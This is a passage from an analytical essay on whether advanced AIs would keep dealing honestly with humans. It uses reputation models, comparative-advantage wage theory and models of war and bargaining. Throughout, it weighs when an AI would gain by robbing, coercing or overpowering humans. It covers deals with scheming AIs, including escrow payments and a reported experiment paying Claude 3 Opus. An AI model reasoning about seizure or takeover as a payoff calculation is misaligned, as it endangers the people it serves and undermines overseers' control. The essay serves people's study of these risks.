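Economists have studied this problem in government debt. Kehoe and Cole (1997), in *Reviving Reputation Models of International Debt*, ask why countries repay foreign banks. If a country can always save abroad, whatever its past conduct, good relations with its banks bring only temporary benefits, which can't support borrowing. But if default would also damage a relationship that has lasting benefits, the country can borrow a great deal. An AI's trade with humans is like the banking relationship, and its trade with other AIs is like the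 lasting one.

The argument holds only if mistreating humans also damages an AI's reputation with other partners. In a companion paper, *Models of Sovereign Debt*, Kehoe and Cole (1997) call a reputation "partial" if conduct in one area affects trust only in that area, and "general" if a government that proves untrustworthy in one relationship looks untrustworthy in others. If the reputation is fully partial, ρ is zero. Milgrom and Roberts likewise expect a firm's conduct in one market to deter rivals in another only if the rivals regard the markets as similar.

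### What other AIs would infer

When an AI robs humans it no longer needs, another AI might conclude that the first AI breaks deals in general, or only that it breaks deals with parties it no longer needs. The right conclusion depends on why others trusted the first AI.

The table shows two AIs that look equally trustworthy to a partner they still need. Other AIs trust one of them mainly for its character, and the other mainly because it depends on its partners.

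| Partner's beliefs | Trusted for its character | Trusted because it needs partners |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps every deal | 60% | 10% |
| It keeps deals only with parties it needs | 10% | 60% |
| It breaks any deal when it sees a quick gain | 30% | 30% |
| **Chance of honest dealing with a needed partner, before it robs humans** | 70% | 70% |
| **The same chance afterward** | 25% | 67% |

After the robbery, other partners know that the AI does not keep every deal. Most of their trust in the AI in the left column rested on the possibility that it did, so a partner who needs a 50% chance of honest dealing will leave. The AI in the right column loses almost no trust, so its reputation gives humans no protection against robbery. This fits Kreps and Wilson's observation that a reputation seems to be more powerful when it is easier to shatter.

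The narrower inference, that the AI cheats only partners it no longer needs, is reasonable if the AI has dealt honestly with everyone it needs and stopped dealing honestly with humans only when their trade had become nearly worthless. Self-interest explains all of that behavior, so the breach gives a valuable partner little reason to worry. AIs that already assume each other to be calculating would naturally draw this inference.

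The broader inference makes more sense if the AI cheated people who were still useful to it, since that suggests it is impatient or bad at judging its own interests. It also makes more sense if the AI had promised to respect human property even after it stopped needing human labor. Breaking that promise shows that its commitments are unreliable once it no longer needs the other party. Partners also may not know how much an AI needs them. A partner that can't tell whether it is still indispensable has little reason to feel safe, even if it believes the AI robs only those it can do without.

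### AIs that expect to become dispensable

Many AIs might have a more personal reason to care. If newer systems keep overtaking older ones, an AI that is indispensable now may later be no more needed than humans are. It would therefore want to know how a partner treats those it no longer needs, and seeing that partner rob humans would be direct evidence.

Such an AI might keep trading with the offender for immediate payment, but refuse to let it hold assets or to accept promises that come due years later. Suppose 20% of W comes from partners who expect to be overtaken, and half of that trade depends on long-term trust. The offender would lose 10% of W, twice the loss needed in the example. But these partners have influence only while their own trade is valuable, so an AI that waits until they too are dispensable can ignore them.

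An AI that fears being robbed has a reason to avoid robbers, but sparing humans will protect it only if a stronger AI would reward it for doing so. The inference alone therefore doesn't give AIs a reason to treat humans well in the hope that stronger AIs will later treat them well. That reason exists only if AIs share a norm about whom it is acceptable to cheat.

*Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) describes the most successful reputation norms in earlier theory, which give a player a good name for cooperating with parties in good standing and for refusing to cooperate with parties in bad standing. Under such a norm, an AI that robbed humans in good standing would lose its own standing, and others could then cheat it without losing theirs. But AIs could rob humans freely if they regarded humans as being in bad standing.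 The norm would also not protect humans if AIs left them out of the reputation system.

A good norm may not take hold, either. Anastassacos and colleagues gave ten simple learning programs a norm that theory says can sustain cooperation. When cooperating gave the other side five times what the cooperator gave up, earlier models predicted about 70% cooperation, but the programs did hardly any better than under a useless norm. They mostly learned to ignore reputations and cheat, since no single program gains by cooperating when all the others cheat. The researchers got better results when they added agents with fixed behavior to steer the others and rewarded programs for strategies that would do well against themselves. These programs were far simpler than current AI systems, but the problem doesn't depend on how clever the players are. An AI loses nothing by treating people badly if other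 AIs ignore how it has treated them.

### Whether anyone would notice or act

Tewolde and colleagues write that reputation can sustain cooperation only if players can see enough of their partners' past dealings and expect to play again. They add that researchers disagree about whether the record should also show whom a player cheated and what the victim had done before. That detail helps observers tell unprovoked cheating from justified punishment, and if an AI cheated only humans, it would let them see that too.

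An AI would find it hard to hide seizing a power plant, but it could more easily understate what it owes or falsely blame a missed delivery on a breakdown. Other AIs would then have to decide whether to believe the humans who complained. If AIs can inspect each other's programs, they may not need to study how a partner has treated humans.

Those who do learn of a breach must also be willing to act on it. Partners who now expect to be cheated will leave for their own sake, but those who feel safe would give up profitable trade by joining a boycott, so they need another reason to join, such as the risk that others will shun anyone who deals with the offender. Suppose half of the AI's business is with partners who find out, and those who then leave account for a tenth of that half. The AI loses 5% of W, or 50, which equals its gain from the seizure. If only a quarter of its business is with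 partners who find out, it must lose a fifth of that quarter for the loss to be the same.

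## Trade theory: how long human work stays worth buying

If other AIs won't punish an AI for robbing people, the value of trading with people may be its only reason not to rob them. That value depends on whether people can still do anything that an AI would rather buy than do itself. The strongest argument that trade will last combines comparative advantage with a limit on how much AI there can be.

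### When a person is the cheaper choice

Hendrickson turns comparative advantage into a rule about costs. People should do a task, j, whenever

**w/L(j) < c/A(j)**

Here w is the wage for an hour of human work, and L(j) is how much of the task a person finishes in that hour. On the other side, c is the price of one unit of computing, and A(j) is how much of the task an AI finishes with that unit. Each side is the cost of getting one piece of work done.

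Suppose the task is inspecting cooling parts. A person inspects 30 an hour, and an AI inspects 600 with a unit of computing that costs $2. The AI could do the person's hour of work with one-twentieth of a unit, which costs 10 cents. Multiplying both sides of the condition by L(j) gives the same answer in general form:

**w < c · L(j)/A(j)**

The right side is the maximum wage. A buyer that cares only about cost will pay a person at most 10 cents an hour for this work, no matter how rich the buyer is or how much the parts are worth. Companies already face this choice, and Neil Thompson (2026), in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, expects them to hand work to AI when it costs less than a person, which may be well after AI can first do the job.

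Hendrickson argues that the ceiling need not fall toward zero as AI improves, because prices will adjust. Better AI increases the demand for computing, which pushes c up, and reduces the demand for labor, which pushes w down. Both changes make people relatively cheaper, so the condition should always hold for some tasks.

| | Parts inspected per unit of computing | Price of a unit | Ceiling on the hourly wage |
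|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 600 | $2 | 10 cents |
| AI twice as productive | 1,200 | $2 | 5 cents |
| The same AI, computing twice as expensive | 1,200 | $4 | 10 cents |
| AI ten times as productive as at first, computing twice as expensive | 6,000 | $4 | 2 cents |

The two adjustments affect workers very differently, though, because more expensive computing raises the ceiling on wages, while a lower wage only keeps the worker under it. Hendrickson accepts that comparative advantage would be little comfort to people whose wages had fallen to subsistence.

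### The argument from scarce computing

How long human work stays worth buying depends heavily on whether computing stays expensive. The best-known argument that it will is from the economics writer Noah Smith, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). Smith accepts that AI may someday be better than people at every task, but argues that the world has only so much computing power at any moment and that people don't use any of it when they work.

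In Smith's example, a gigaflop of computing power could produce $1,000 of value by acting as a doctor for an hour, or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor would produce $200. Replacing the doctor with the AI would gain $800 in medicine but lose $2,000 in engineering, so the human keeps the job despite producing a fifth as much value as the AI would there.

This result depends on the price of computing. An hour with the human doctor is worth a fifth of an hour with the AI, so a fifth of a gigaflop would replace it. Suppose the world builds so many computers that a gigaflop costs only $50. An AI could then replace the human doctor's hour for $10, so she could charge no more than that, even though she would be as good a doctor as before.

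Smith doesn't think abundance would have this effect. In his view, more AI makes society richer, and a richer society wants to spend more on whatever AI does best, so he expects the opportunity cost of using AI to keep rising without limit. Economists can use a model to examine whether the value of computing changes this way as its quantity grows.

### What happens when computing keeps growing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy in which people, computers or both can do each kind of work, ω. The amount that gets done is

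**X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω)/α(ω)**

where L(ω) is the human labor spent on the work, Q(ω) is the computing spent on it, and α(ω) is the amount of computing that replaces one unit of labor. Restrepo assumes that α(ω) eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, including physical and social work, and that total computing grows without bound. Doubling the amount of every kind of work doubles output.

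The model separates "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy, from "supplementary" work, such as hospitality. The economy can't keep growing unless bottleneck work expands or becomes infinitely valuable, but it can grow without more supplementary work. Computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them, and some supplementary work may remain entirely human. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output settles at

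**Y = A × (Q + H)**

Here Q is all the computing in the economy, H is the computing it would take to replace every worker, and A is now the output from one unit of computing. Each worker earns A times the computing needed to replace them, which equals the wage ceiling. People who do the remaining supplementary work earn less than their replacement cost, since otherwise it would be profitable to automate their work.

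Wages therefore stay above zero. Restrepo also shows that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI. They could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so an efficient market must pay them at least that much. But their share of total income falls toward zero, because Q keeps growing and H doesn't. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁸ operations per second, and that the world's computers could one day perform 10⁵⁴. On those figures, eight billion people would contribute less than one part in 10²⁶ of total computation.

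The basic model doesn't support Smith's claim that AI's opportunity cost will rise forever. Doubling computing only about doubles output, so the value of each unit of computing settles at A no matter how rich society becomes. When Restrepo adds scientific progress, each unit of computing becomes more productive over time, and his equations imply that wages rise too. So the ceiling keeps rising only if technology keeps improving, not just because there is more computing.

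### Who keeps the gain from human work

Workers benefit from a positive wage, but the honesty condition depends on what the AI gains. In Restrepo's formula, the owners of computing receive A × Q. If everyone stopped working, output would fall by A × H, exactly what workers had been earning, and the owners would still receive A × Q. An AI that owned its computers would lose nothing, so human trade value, v, would be zero even though anyone could find work at a positive wage.

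The example of Adam and Betty shows how this can happen. Adam gained from trade because he bought bananas for 3 carrots each, when growing a banana himself would have meant giving up 4. Now suppose there are many Adams, and they want far more bananas than Betty can supply. They grow the rest themselves, giving up 4 carrots for each banana, and bid against each other for Betty's until the price is also 4. Betty does better than before, but the Adams gain nothing from trading with her. Restrepo notes that comparative advantage works this way when one side is much larger. The larger side produces both goods, and its own costs set the price.

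The wage ceiling therefore also limits v. If replacing an hour of human work would cost 10 cents, the worker and the AI have at most 10 cents to divide. The AI gains 6 cents if the wage is 4 cents and nothing if the wage is 10. When AIs compete for workers, wages rise and v falls. A single AI that hired everyone could hold wages down and keep most of the gain, so it would have more to lose by cheating. People could also sell their work below the market price to give AIs a reason to be honest, but they could give up at most 10 cents an hour.

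Labor's falling share of income doesn't by itself show that human work has lost value. *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (Tabarrok 2026) discusses an extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists in which labor's share falls from 60% to 45.2% by 2030. Since AI also makes the economy 32.4% larger, total labor income hardly changes. Whether total labor income or labor's share is the better guide to AI's incentive to stay honest depends on D, the gain from cheating. If D stays fixed, an unchanged level of trade protects humans as well as before. If land and buildings become more valuable as the economy grows, D rises too, and the falling share is a better guide to the danger.

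### What copying does to wages

People's skills are expensive partly because nobody can make more skilled people quickly, but a company can run another copy of an AI as soon as it has the computing power. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) ask in *The Economics of Intelligence* how this difference would change the economy, and they emphasize both how skilled AI agents are and how well they coordinate with each other.

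*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) starts with a model economy of six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers the reverse. Since a firm needs both skills, a coder or writer working alone has an overall competence of only 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of each has 5. Then firms gain access to an AI that is about as competent as the average person working alone. It can't match the mixed teams, so all fourteen people keep working. But the wage for coders and writers falls from 4.15 to 2.90, and the coordinators' wage falls from 2.41 to 1.30, because firms run copies of the AI until the extra output drives prices down.

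If the AI becomes better than everyone at both coding and writing, but no better at coordinating, wages fall to 0.39 and 0.48. Anyone who stays out of production gets 0.25, so people have little left to gain from working. Imas expects AI's impact to appear in wages before employment. If he is right, human work could lose most of its value to buyers while employment figures still look normal.

Better coordination has a different effect. Human organizations become less productive beyond a certain size because attention is limited, information gets lost in handoffs, and people have their own careers to consider. Copies of one AI could share everything they know about a task and pursue the same objective. Past a threshold, AI firms would become more productive as they grew, and a single giant firm could take over a large market. Human specialists still find work in a small market, where size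 matters less, even when AI has just overtaken people at everything. Imas and colleagues don't model what happens if AI keeps improving.

Those jobs also depend on people accepting very low pay. In another version, people can get 1 instead of 0.25 by staying out of production. Once AI coordination improves enough, AI-only firms become cheaper than human firms, and the number of specialists with jobs drops from twelve to zero in one step, so human trade value would vanish rather than decline gradually.

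### When wages don't cover the cost of living

Comparative advantage doesn't rule out wages too low to live on. At 10 cents an hour, for example, someone who works 2,000 hours a year earns $200. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) guesses that wages have about a 1-in-3 chance of falling below what people need to survive within 20 years, and a 2-in-3 chance within 100. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can replace people in every kind of work.

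The argument uses a standard formula for output:

**Output = T · Lᵃ · Kᵇ · Nᶜ, with a + b + c = 1**

T is the level of technology, L is the combined labor of people and AIs, K is physical capital such as factories, and N is land. Each exponent is a positive number that measures how strongly output depends on its input. Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1. If AI multiplies the labor supply by ten and nothing else changes, the wage falls by 60%. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage falls by only 21%, because land is then the only input in short supply. A 26% improvement in technology would cancel that fall.

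Barnett thinks technological progress could offset the downward pressure of added AI labor on wages for many years, but not forever. Even 1% annual growth in productivity would multiply it by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, which is hard to reconcile with physical limits. Once innovation slows, adding more AI labor drives wages down to the cost of keeping the cheapest worker running. That used to be the cost of a human's food and shelter, but with AI it would be the cost of an AI's energy, which could be lower.

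Smith takes this possibility seriously and compares it to what happened to horses. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but keeping them took urban land and human effort that became more valuable in other uses. People and AI both need energy. If AI's owners bid up the price of energy far enough, people might not be able to afford food.

The effect on human workers therefore depends on which resource limits AI. A shortage of chips raises the cost of AI but not the cost of feeding people, so it helps human workers. A shortage of energy raises both. If energy were the only cost of running an AI or supporting a person, doubling its price would double both the wage ceiling and the cost of living. People who needed more energy than an AI to do the same work could then not earn a living from it at any energy price.

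Smith thinks chips are the tighter limit for now, because the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little. He also expects governments to step in before people starve. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he added that the economic danger of AI was less that it would take all the jobs than that it would use up land and energy, and he favored some limit on data centers.

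AI already competes with workers for capital. In *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, Krugman (2026) calculates that the $8.2 billion needed for a large data center would support more than 10,000 jobs elsewhere in the US economy, but only about 100 in the data center. He estimates that the money going into data centers through 2032 will employ roughly ten million fewer workers than it would have in other industries. He expects this to lower wages rather than put ten million more people out of work.

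People could earn very low wages without being poor. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off, because they can live on income from investments even as wages collapse. Someone with enough investment income could also afford to work for 5 cents an hour, so people could keep selling their labor at wages below subsistence. But living on investments depends on AIs respecting what people own. As wages shrink, v falls, and as investments grow, D rises, so people come to rely on AI's honesty just as its reason for honesty weakens. Renting land to AIs could keep v higher, but an AI might be able to take the land instead.

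### The cost of dealing with people

The examples so far assume that trade itself costs nothing. In practice, an AI that hires someone has to explain the task, wait for the work and check it. Write t for what this costs per hour of human work. The condition becomes

**w + t < c · L(j)/A(j)**

If t is 12 cents and the ceiling is 10, the AI loses money even when the person works for free, so lower wages can't make the trade worthwhile. Adam would have the same problem if he could grow 6 carrots in the time it took to collect Betty's bananas, since buying the bananas saves him only 5 carrots.

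More expensive computing wouldn't help either, if instructing people and checking their work also use computing. In the inspection example, an hour of human work saves one-twentieth of a unit of computing. If explaining and checking that work takes one-sixteenth of a unit, the AI uses more computing than it saves, whatever computing costs. As AI gets better at inspecting parts, an hour of human help saves less computing. Unless the computing needed to manage people falls just as fast, the AI will eventually do better to inspect every part itself. This is a gap in Hendrickson's argument, because no change in w or c would then make human help worth buying.

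A partner can be useful and still be too hard to trade with. Katja Grace (2023) argues that ants would be well worth hiring, in reply to the common claim that a powerful AI wouldn't trade with humans, just as humans don't trade with ants. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, keep other insects off crops and repair cracks that people can't reach. She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about $3 worth of food a day and might clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5. Human cleaners charge about $35 an hour.

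Grace argues that people don't hire ants because people can't tell ants what to do or what they would get in return. Ants may also lack the memory to keep an agreement for five minutes. In the condition above, ants have value but t is too high for trade. AI can talk to people, so this obstacle doesn't apply, and the two sides don't need to share every concept to make a simple deal. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of the case for trading with ants, since even a superhuman AI has other uses for its time.

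But Grace also points out that ants can do many things humans can't, while AI may eventually do everything humans can. People might then be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to people. Communication keeps t down, but it doesn't stop the wage ceiling from falling.

### New tasks, human buyers and limits on AI

Economists who expect human work to keep its value often point to new tasks. Smith notes that the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after adjusting for inflation, despite decades of automation. Digital marketing and dance therapy weren't jobs in 1950. Hendrickson adds that as labor gets cheaper, people have more reason to invent tasks that use it. This is strong evidence about machines that can do only some kinds of work, but Barnett objects that AGI could do the new tasks too. Each new task would then have its own wage ceiling, and inventing more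 tasks would raise v only if people were cheap relative to computing at some of them.

Some customers will also prefer a human therapist or musician, even if an AI is better. Restrepo doubts that this preference would survive every improvement in AI. He imagines an AI therapist that knows the patient perfectly, never gets tired and is available at any hour, and asks whether people would still insist on a human one. Even if they did, their preference would mostly sustain trade among humans, which gives an AI no reason to be honest. v would increase only if the AI itself wanted something from people that a machine couldn't supply, and an AI that cares only about finding prime numbers wouldn't want therapy or music.

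Limits on computing are a more direct remedy. If governments restrict data centers, c stays higher and so does the wage ceiling. But scarcity also makes chips and power plants more valuable, so an AI would gain more by seizing them. A limit protects people only if it raises the value of their work by more than it raises the gain from seizure, or if someone can enforce it.

Some rough numbers show that v can be positive and still be too small to make honesty worthwhile for an AI. Suppose replacing a worker with computing would cost $200 a year, and the worker accepts almost no pay, so the AI saves nearly $200 a year by trading with the worker instead. At a yearly discount factor of 0.95, and with no further decline in v, future trade with that worker is worth about $3,800 to the AI. Krugman puts fixed assets in the United States at around $700,000 per worker. If an AI could seize them at no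 cost and valued them at that price, honesty would be worthwhile only if trade brought it about $37,000 per worker each year after wages, or more than $18 for every hour worked. Seizure would have costs, so the real threshold could be much lower. But comparative advantage shows only that v is above zero at some wage, and gives no reason to expect $37,000 rather than $200 or a few cents.

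## The objection that an AI could take instead of trade

The theory of comparative advantage shows that two parties can both do better by trading than by not trading. But a powerful AI could also rob people, force them to work, or get rid of them and use their land for something else. The theory doesn't compare trade with any of these options.

### What the theory leaves out

Suppose Adam, from the example of the two growers, is an AI that can put another copy of itself to work on any plot of land it gets. Adam still gains 5 carrots a season by buying Betty's bananas. But a copy working on Betty's plot could grow another 80 carrots a season. At a discount factor of 0.95, all future trade with Betty is worth 95 carrots to Adam, and her plot is worth 1,520.

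More patience wouldn't make Adam more honest. Patience can protect a one-time prize such as Betty's shed. But her land pays off every season, just as trade does, so patience raises the value of land and trade in proportion. If Adam can take the plot at no cost, the honesty condition becomes

**v ≥ r**

where r is what the AI could earn per period from the resources that humans now use. Here v is 5 and r is 80.

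If Adam could force Betty to work, he would still want her to grow bananas rather than carrots, because that is where her comparative advantage lies, but he wouldn't have to pay her 15 carrots for them. Comparative advantage determines who should do which work, but whether Betty also benefits depends on her being able to refuse and keep what she has.

Horses often come up in this debate because cars took over their work. But horses never agreed to work for their owners and couldn't leave, so the theory of trade didn't apply to them. It would not apply to people either if an AI could ignore their refusals.

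An older version of the objection is that an AI could replace humans with better trading partners. If a newer machine could grow 20 bananas a season on Betty's plot and would sell them at the same price, Adam would gain 20 carrots a season from trade instead of 5. He would therefore want the machine to have the land, even though he benefits from trading with Betty.

### A little sunlight

Yudkowsky applied this objection to the solar system in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He was answering the claim that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because space has so many other resources. If a superintelligence built a shell around the Sun to capture all its light, leaving a gap for Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 ten-billionths of that light, the share that reaches Earth. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune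 is about $77, and Arnault won't give someone $77 just because he can easily afford it.

Yudkowsky compares humans trying to trade for the sunlight to someone trying to get $77 from Arnault by selling him an Oreo cookie. Even if Arnault valued the cookie that highly, he could buy one for less elsewhere. Yudkowsky accepts the theory of comparative advantage, but to trade for the sunlight, humans would have to use it to make something that the superintelligence valued more than anything it could make with the same light. This is the condition v ≥ r again, which doesn't depend on the superintelligence's total wealth.

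The argument assumes that at least one superintelligence would want all the sunlight. Yudkowsky expects this because companies train AIs to persist at hard problems and would replace any that were content to do very little. He says the argument shows only that the size of the solar system wouldn't protect people from an AI that didn't care about them. An AI that did care could keep them alive with very little energy. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, or roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

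Because a superintelligence would give up so little by sparing Earth, a very small risk could also be enough to protect it. If taking Earth's sunlight carried even a 1-in-2-billion chance of losing everything else, a superintelligence that cared only about its expected income would do better to leave Earth alone.

However, the figure of 4.5 ten-billionths applies to an AI that already controls the rest of the Sun's output. When an AI is just starting out, humans own nearly all the factories, mines and power plants within its reach. D is then very large compared with what the AI has, although the AI is also at its weakest and needs people most.

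### Promises that come due too late

People who expect to have little to sell later could try to use their bargaining power now, by helping an AI grow more powerful in return for a promise that it will look after them. But when the promise came due, the AI would no longer need human trade, so the only future gains it might lose by breaking its word would be from trade with other AIs.

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, Yudkowsky and Soares give two reasons to expect the AI to break its promises. The first is that it would probably have no built-in sense of honor. People sometimes keep their word even when they would gain by cheating. The usual explanation is that a good reputation helped our ancestors, and evolution could more easily give people a general dislike of cheating than make them honest only when their reputation was at stake. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI training would happen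 to produce the same general dislike.

They accept that weaker AIs trained to talk like honorable people may keep their deals. But they expect this habit to break down as an AI becomes superintelligent, and they point out that few adults feel bound by promises they made at age four. This is a prediction about AI training, which game theory can't settle. An AI that learns from human writing might pick up honesty by imitation, without going through anything like human evolution. It would then be the honest type that reputation theory describes, at least until further training changed it.

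The other, practical reason is that the AI gains nothing by keeping its side of a deal once humans can't punish it. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a case in which both sides badly need a deal because a reckless developer is two months away from building a rival superintelligence that would destroy both humanity and the first AI. Even if the first AI can bind itself to a promise, the humans can't distinguish a binding promise from a lie, or from an honest mistake by an AI that doesn't know how it will reason once it is far more capable.

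A used-car buyer has the same problem. Suppose a working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. The buyer should pay only if the car is at least 80% likely to work. If the sellers can see that the buyer knows nothing about cars, they will offer the broken ones. An AI might likewise be honest only with people who can check whether it is. If humans would have released any AI that made the right promise, the AI can later reason that its release did not depend on whether it would keep the promise.

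Programs that can inspect each other can get around this problem. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, studied programs that read each other's code before playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages. Although each one's choice depends on the other's, a result in logic known as Löb's theorem ensures that both can find the proof they need. If the other program won't cooperate, FairBot can't prove that it will, so FairBot doesn't cooperate either.

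How FairBot treats another program now depends on what that program will do later. To get the same result, humans would need to read an AI as well as FairBot reads the other program, and also work out how the superintelligence it became would make decisions. Two superintelligences might therefore be able to make binding deals with each other when neither could make one with humans.

Humans could lose the chance to make some deals if they wait until they understand AI better. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some deals benefit both sides only while neither knows how the future will turn out. If each side has an even chance of ending up in control, both may prefer a guaranteed share to the gamble. Once one side has won, it has no reason to agree to share.

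### The case for compromise

Barnett instead pictures many AIs of varying ability joining an economy that already has laws and property rights. They could own property, work for wages and buy what they want, and a more capable AI would earn more. He points out that workers trade with billionaires, and that some countries with almost no army have neighbors who don't invade them. He thinks this is because even the stronger side usually loses more by fighting than by compromising, not because it is generous.

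Barnett expects AIs to enforce the law even if humans are too weak to do so, because AIs also need secure property to make long-term plans. To rob humans as a group, AIs would have to agree on whom to rob, and he doubts that they would settle on all humans and no AIs. Some AIs might be no smarter than people, for example, and AIs that work for a living might turn against all property owners, whether human or AI. In terms of the honesty condition, Barnett is arguing that an AI that robbed humans would lose a lot of its other business and run a serious risk of punishment.

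This argument is good against a lone thief but weaker against a group of AIs that agree to protect only one another's property. They could exclude biological beings, much as countries distinguish between citizens and foreigners. Barnett replies that AIs that expect to be overtaken would not want to set that precedent, but they would worry less about it if they could foresee who would hold power from then on.

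The claim that fighting is more wasteful than compromise comes from a standard model of war, which Goldstein applies to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*. Two sides divide a pot of resources. If they fight, the winner takes everything that the war doesn't destroy. The last column of the table shows which human shares would leave both sides better off than fighting.

| AI's chance of winning | Share destroyed by war | AI's expected share from war | Humans' expected share from war | Human share in a deal that beats war for both |
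|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% to 60% |
| 90% | 20% | 72% | 8% | 8% to 28% |
| 100% | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0% to 20% |
| 100% | 1% | 99% | 0% | 0% to 1% |

Even an AI that is certain to win a fight with humans does better by settling if fighting would destroy something. But it will never offer humans more than it saves by not fighting, so if it finds a way to defeat them with almost no damage, it will offer them almost nothing.

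A settlement of that kind could leave most people badly off. Eight billion people living as densely as people in Bangladesh would take up about 4% of the world's land, and farming now uses about a third of the world's land. An AI that wanted to expand quickly might be especially reluctant to give up resources early on, when it could use them to build more factories and power plants. A small share of a much larger future economy might support everyone in comfort, but people would need enough to live on until the economy grew that large.

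Goldstein mainly worries that the two sides may fail to reach a settlement or keep to it. They may disagree about who would win a war, because AI abilities are hard to measure and no such war has ever happened. They may also lack shared limits that would keep a conflict from spreading, since an AI may have no cities or civilians of its own to protect.

The danger most relevant to shrinking human trade is a shift in power. Suppose each side has a 50% chance of winning a war today, and war destroys 20% of the resources in dispute. Each side expects to get 40% by fighting, so both prefer an even split. If the AI's chance of winning later rises to 95%, it can expect 76% from fighting and will no longer accept half. Humans who foresee this expect to be left with at most 24%, so they may do better to attack now. Both sides would prefer a lasting even split to war now, but the AI can't credibly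 promise to keep to it once it is stronger.

Barnett mentions disagreements over strength and commitment problems among the standard causes of war, but sees no good reason to expect them between humans and AI. He doesn't regard peace as certain, however, and has put the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at around 5%, assuming AI transforms the economy this century.

### Deals in which humans pay last

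People don't have to depend on an AI's promise if the AI does its part first. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) proposes deals with AIs that secretly work against their developers but have little chance of taking over. The AI might reveal its real goals, report security flaws, or stop sabotaging safety research. In return, humans would donate money to a foundation that represents the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until humans could check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

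An AI in this position may not have a better option, since its developer will probably soon replace it with a system that has different goals. The money in escrow also gives it a reason to want humans to stay in control, because a later AI that took over might never pay what it is owed.

People could also ask the AI to pay in advance. This works best with things it can't take back, such as the published recipe for a new medicine. If it pays with land or company shares, people then have to protect them from the AI, and D grows with every payment.

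How much humans have to offer depends on how the AI values large gains. In *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* (2025), Lukas Finnveden, an analyst at Redwood Research, considers a united group of AIs for whom twice the resources are always worth twice the risk. Suppose humans sincerely offer them half of all future resources, but have only a 50% chance of delivering. If the AIs halve the offer's value again because they can't fully trust the evidence, it is worth 12.5% of future resources to them. Finnveden estimates this might deter a takeover attempt with a 10% chance of success. He is more hopeful about AIs with different goals, since they would have trouble trusting one another too.

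Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs to care much less about each additional dollar as they get richer. In its main example, an AI values wealth of w dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01w), which can never exceed 1. The AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it almost unlimited wealth and humans have a 51% chance of paying what they promise, so an offer of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. In effect, this training makes D smaller, because controlling the universe is worth only slightly more to this AI than a few hundred dollars.

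The offer works only if the AI thinks that payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. Forethought accepts that no offer would work on an AI that was nearly certain to win. Redwood Research likewise expects powerful AIs with large ambitions to ignore such offers and try to take over. The proposal could still help people prepare for those AIs while weaker ones have a reason to cooperate.

Work from 2026 on deals with misaligned AI describes several barriers, which can add up even if none is decisive. The two sides may have too little to gain, especially if humans can't or won't offer what the AI wants. The AI may doubt that the offer is real, or expect humans to take the money back later, since it has no legal right to own anything. Humans can often immediately check evidence that an AI is misaligned, but they may need months or years to judge whether its safety research was any good,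 and they may never be able to confirm that it has given up plans to take over.

Trust is a particular problem because developers often test AIs in made-up situations. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* (2026), Alexa Pan of Redwood Research explains that developers have a strong incentive to trick AIs into revealing misalignment, so AIs will be wary when offered a deal. The article also warns that paying for evidence of past scheming could encourage an AI to scheme and keep evidence of it.

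Transformer describes an experiment in which researchers let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks and offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. The model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated the money. But the money had no more effect on its behavior than a chance to take its objections to Anthropic's head of model welfare. The experiment suggests that a real offer can change what a model does, but it is little evidence of what would persuade a much more capable AI to give up a good chance of taking over.

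*Agenda: Infrastructure for Trading with Partially Misaligned AIs* (2026) expresses optimism that there is room for deals with many misaligned AIs, but finds that the infrastructure for making such deals doesn't exist yet.

### What each side has to assume

The chance that seizure succeeds can matter far more than the value of trade. Suppose Adam would lose his own plot, also worth 1,520 carrots, if he tried to take Betty's and failed. If he succeeded, he would have both plots, worth 3,040. If he deals honestly, he keeps his own plot and trades with Betty, which together are worth 1,615. He therefore does better by trying to seize her plot if his chance of success is above about 53%. If Betty had nothing to sell him, the threshold would be 50%, so nearly all of her protection comes from Adam's fear of losing his own land rather than from her bananas.

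Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have to assume that the AI is very likely to win or that it has little to lose. Under present law, the second assumption could be true fairly early, because an AI that expects its developer to shut it down anyway has little to lose. Barnett has to assume that power will remain divided among AIs that would punish a thief. Giving AIs property and legal rights would support his argument, because they would then have something to lose, but it could also make them strong enough to win.

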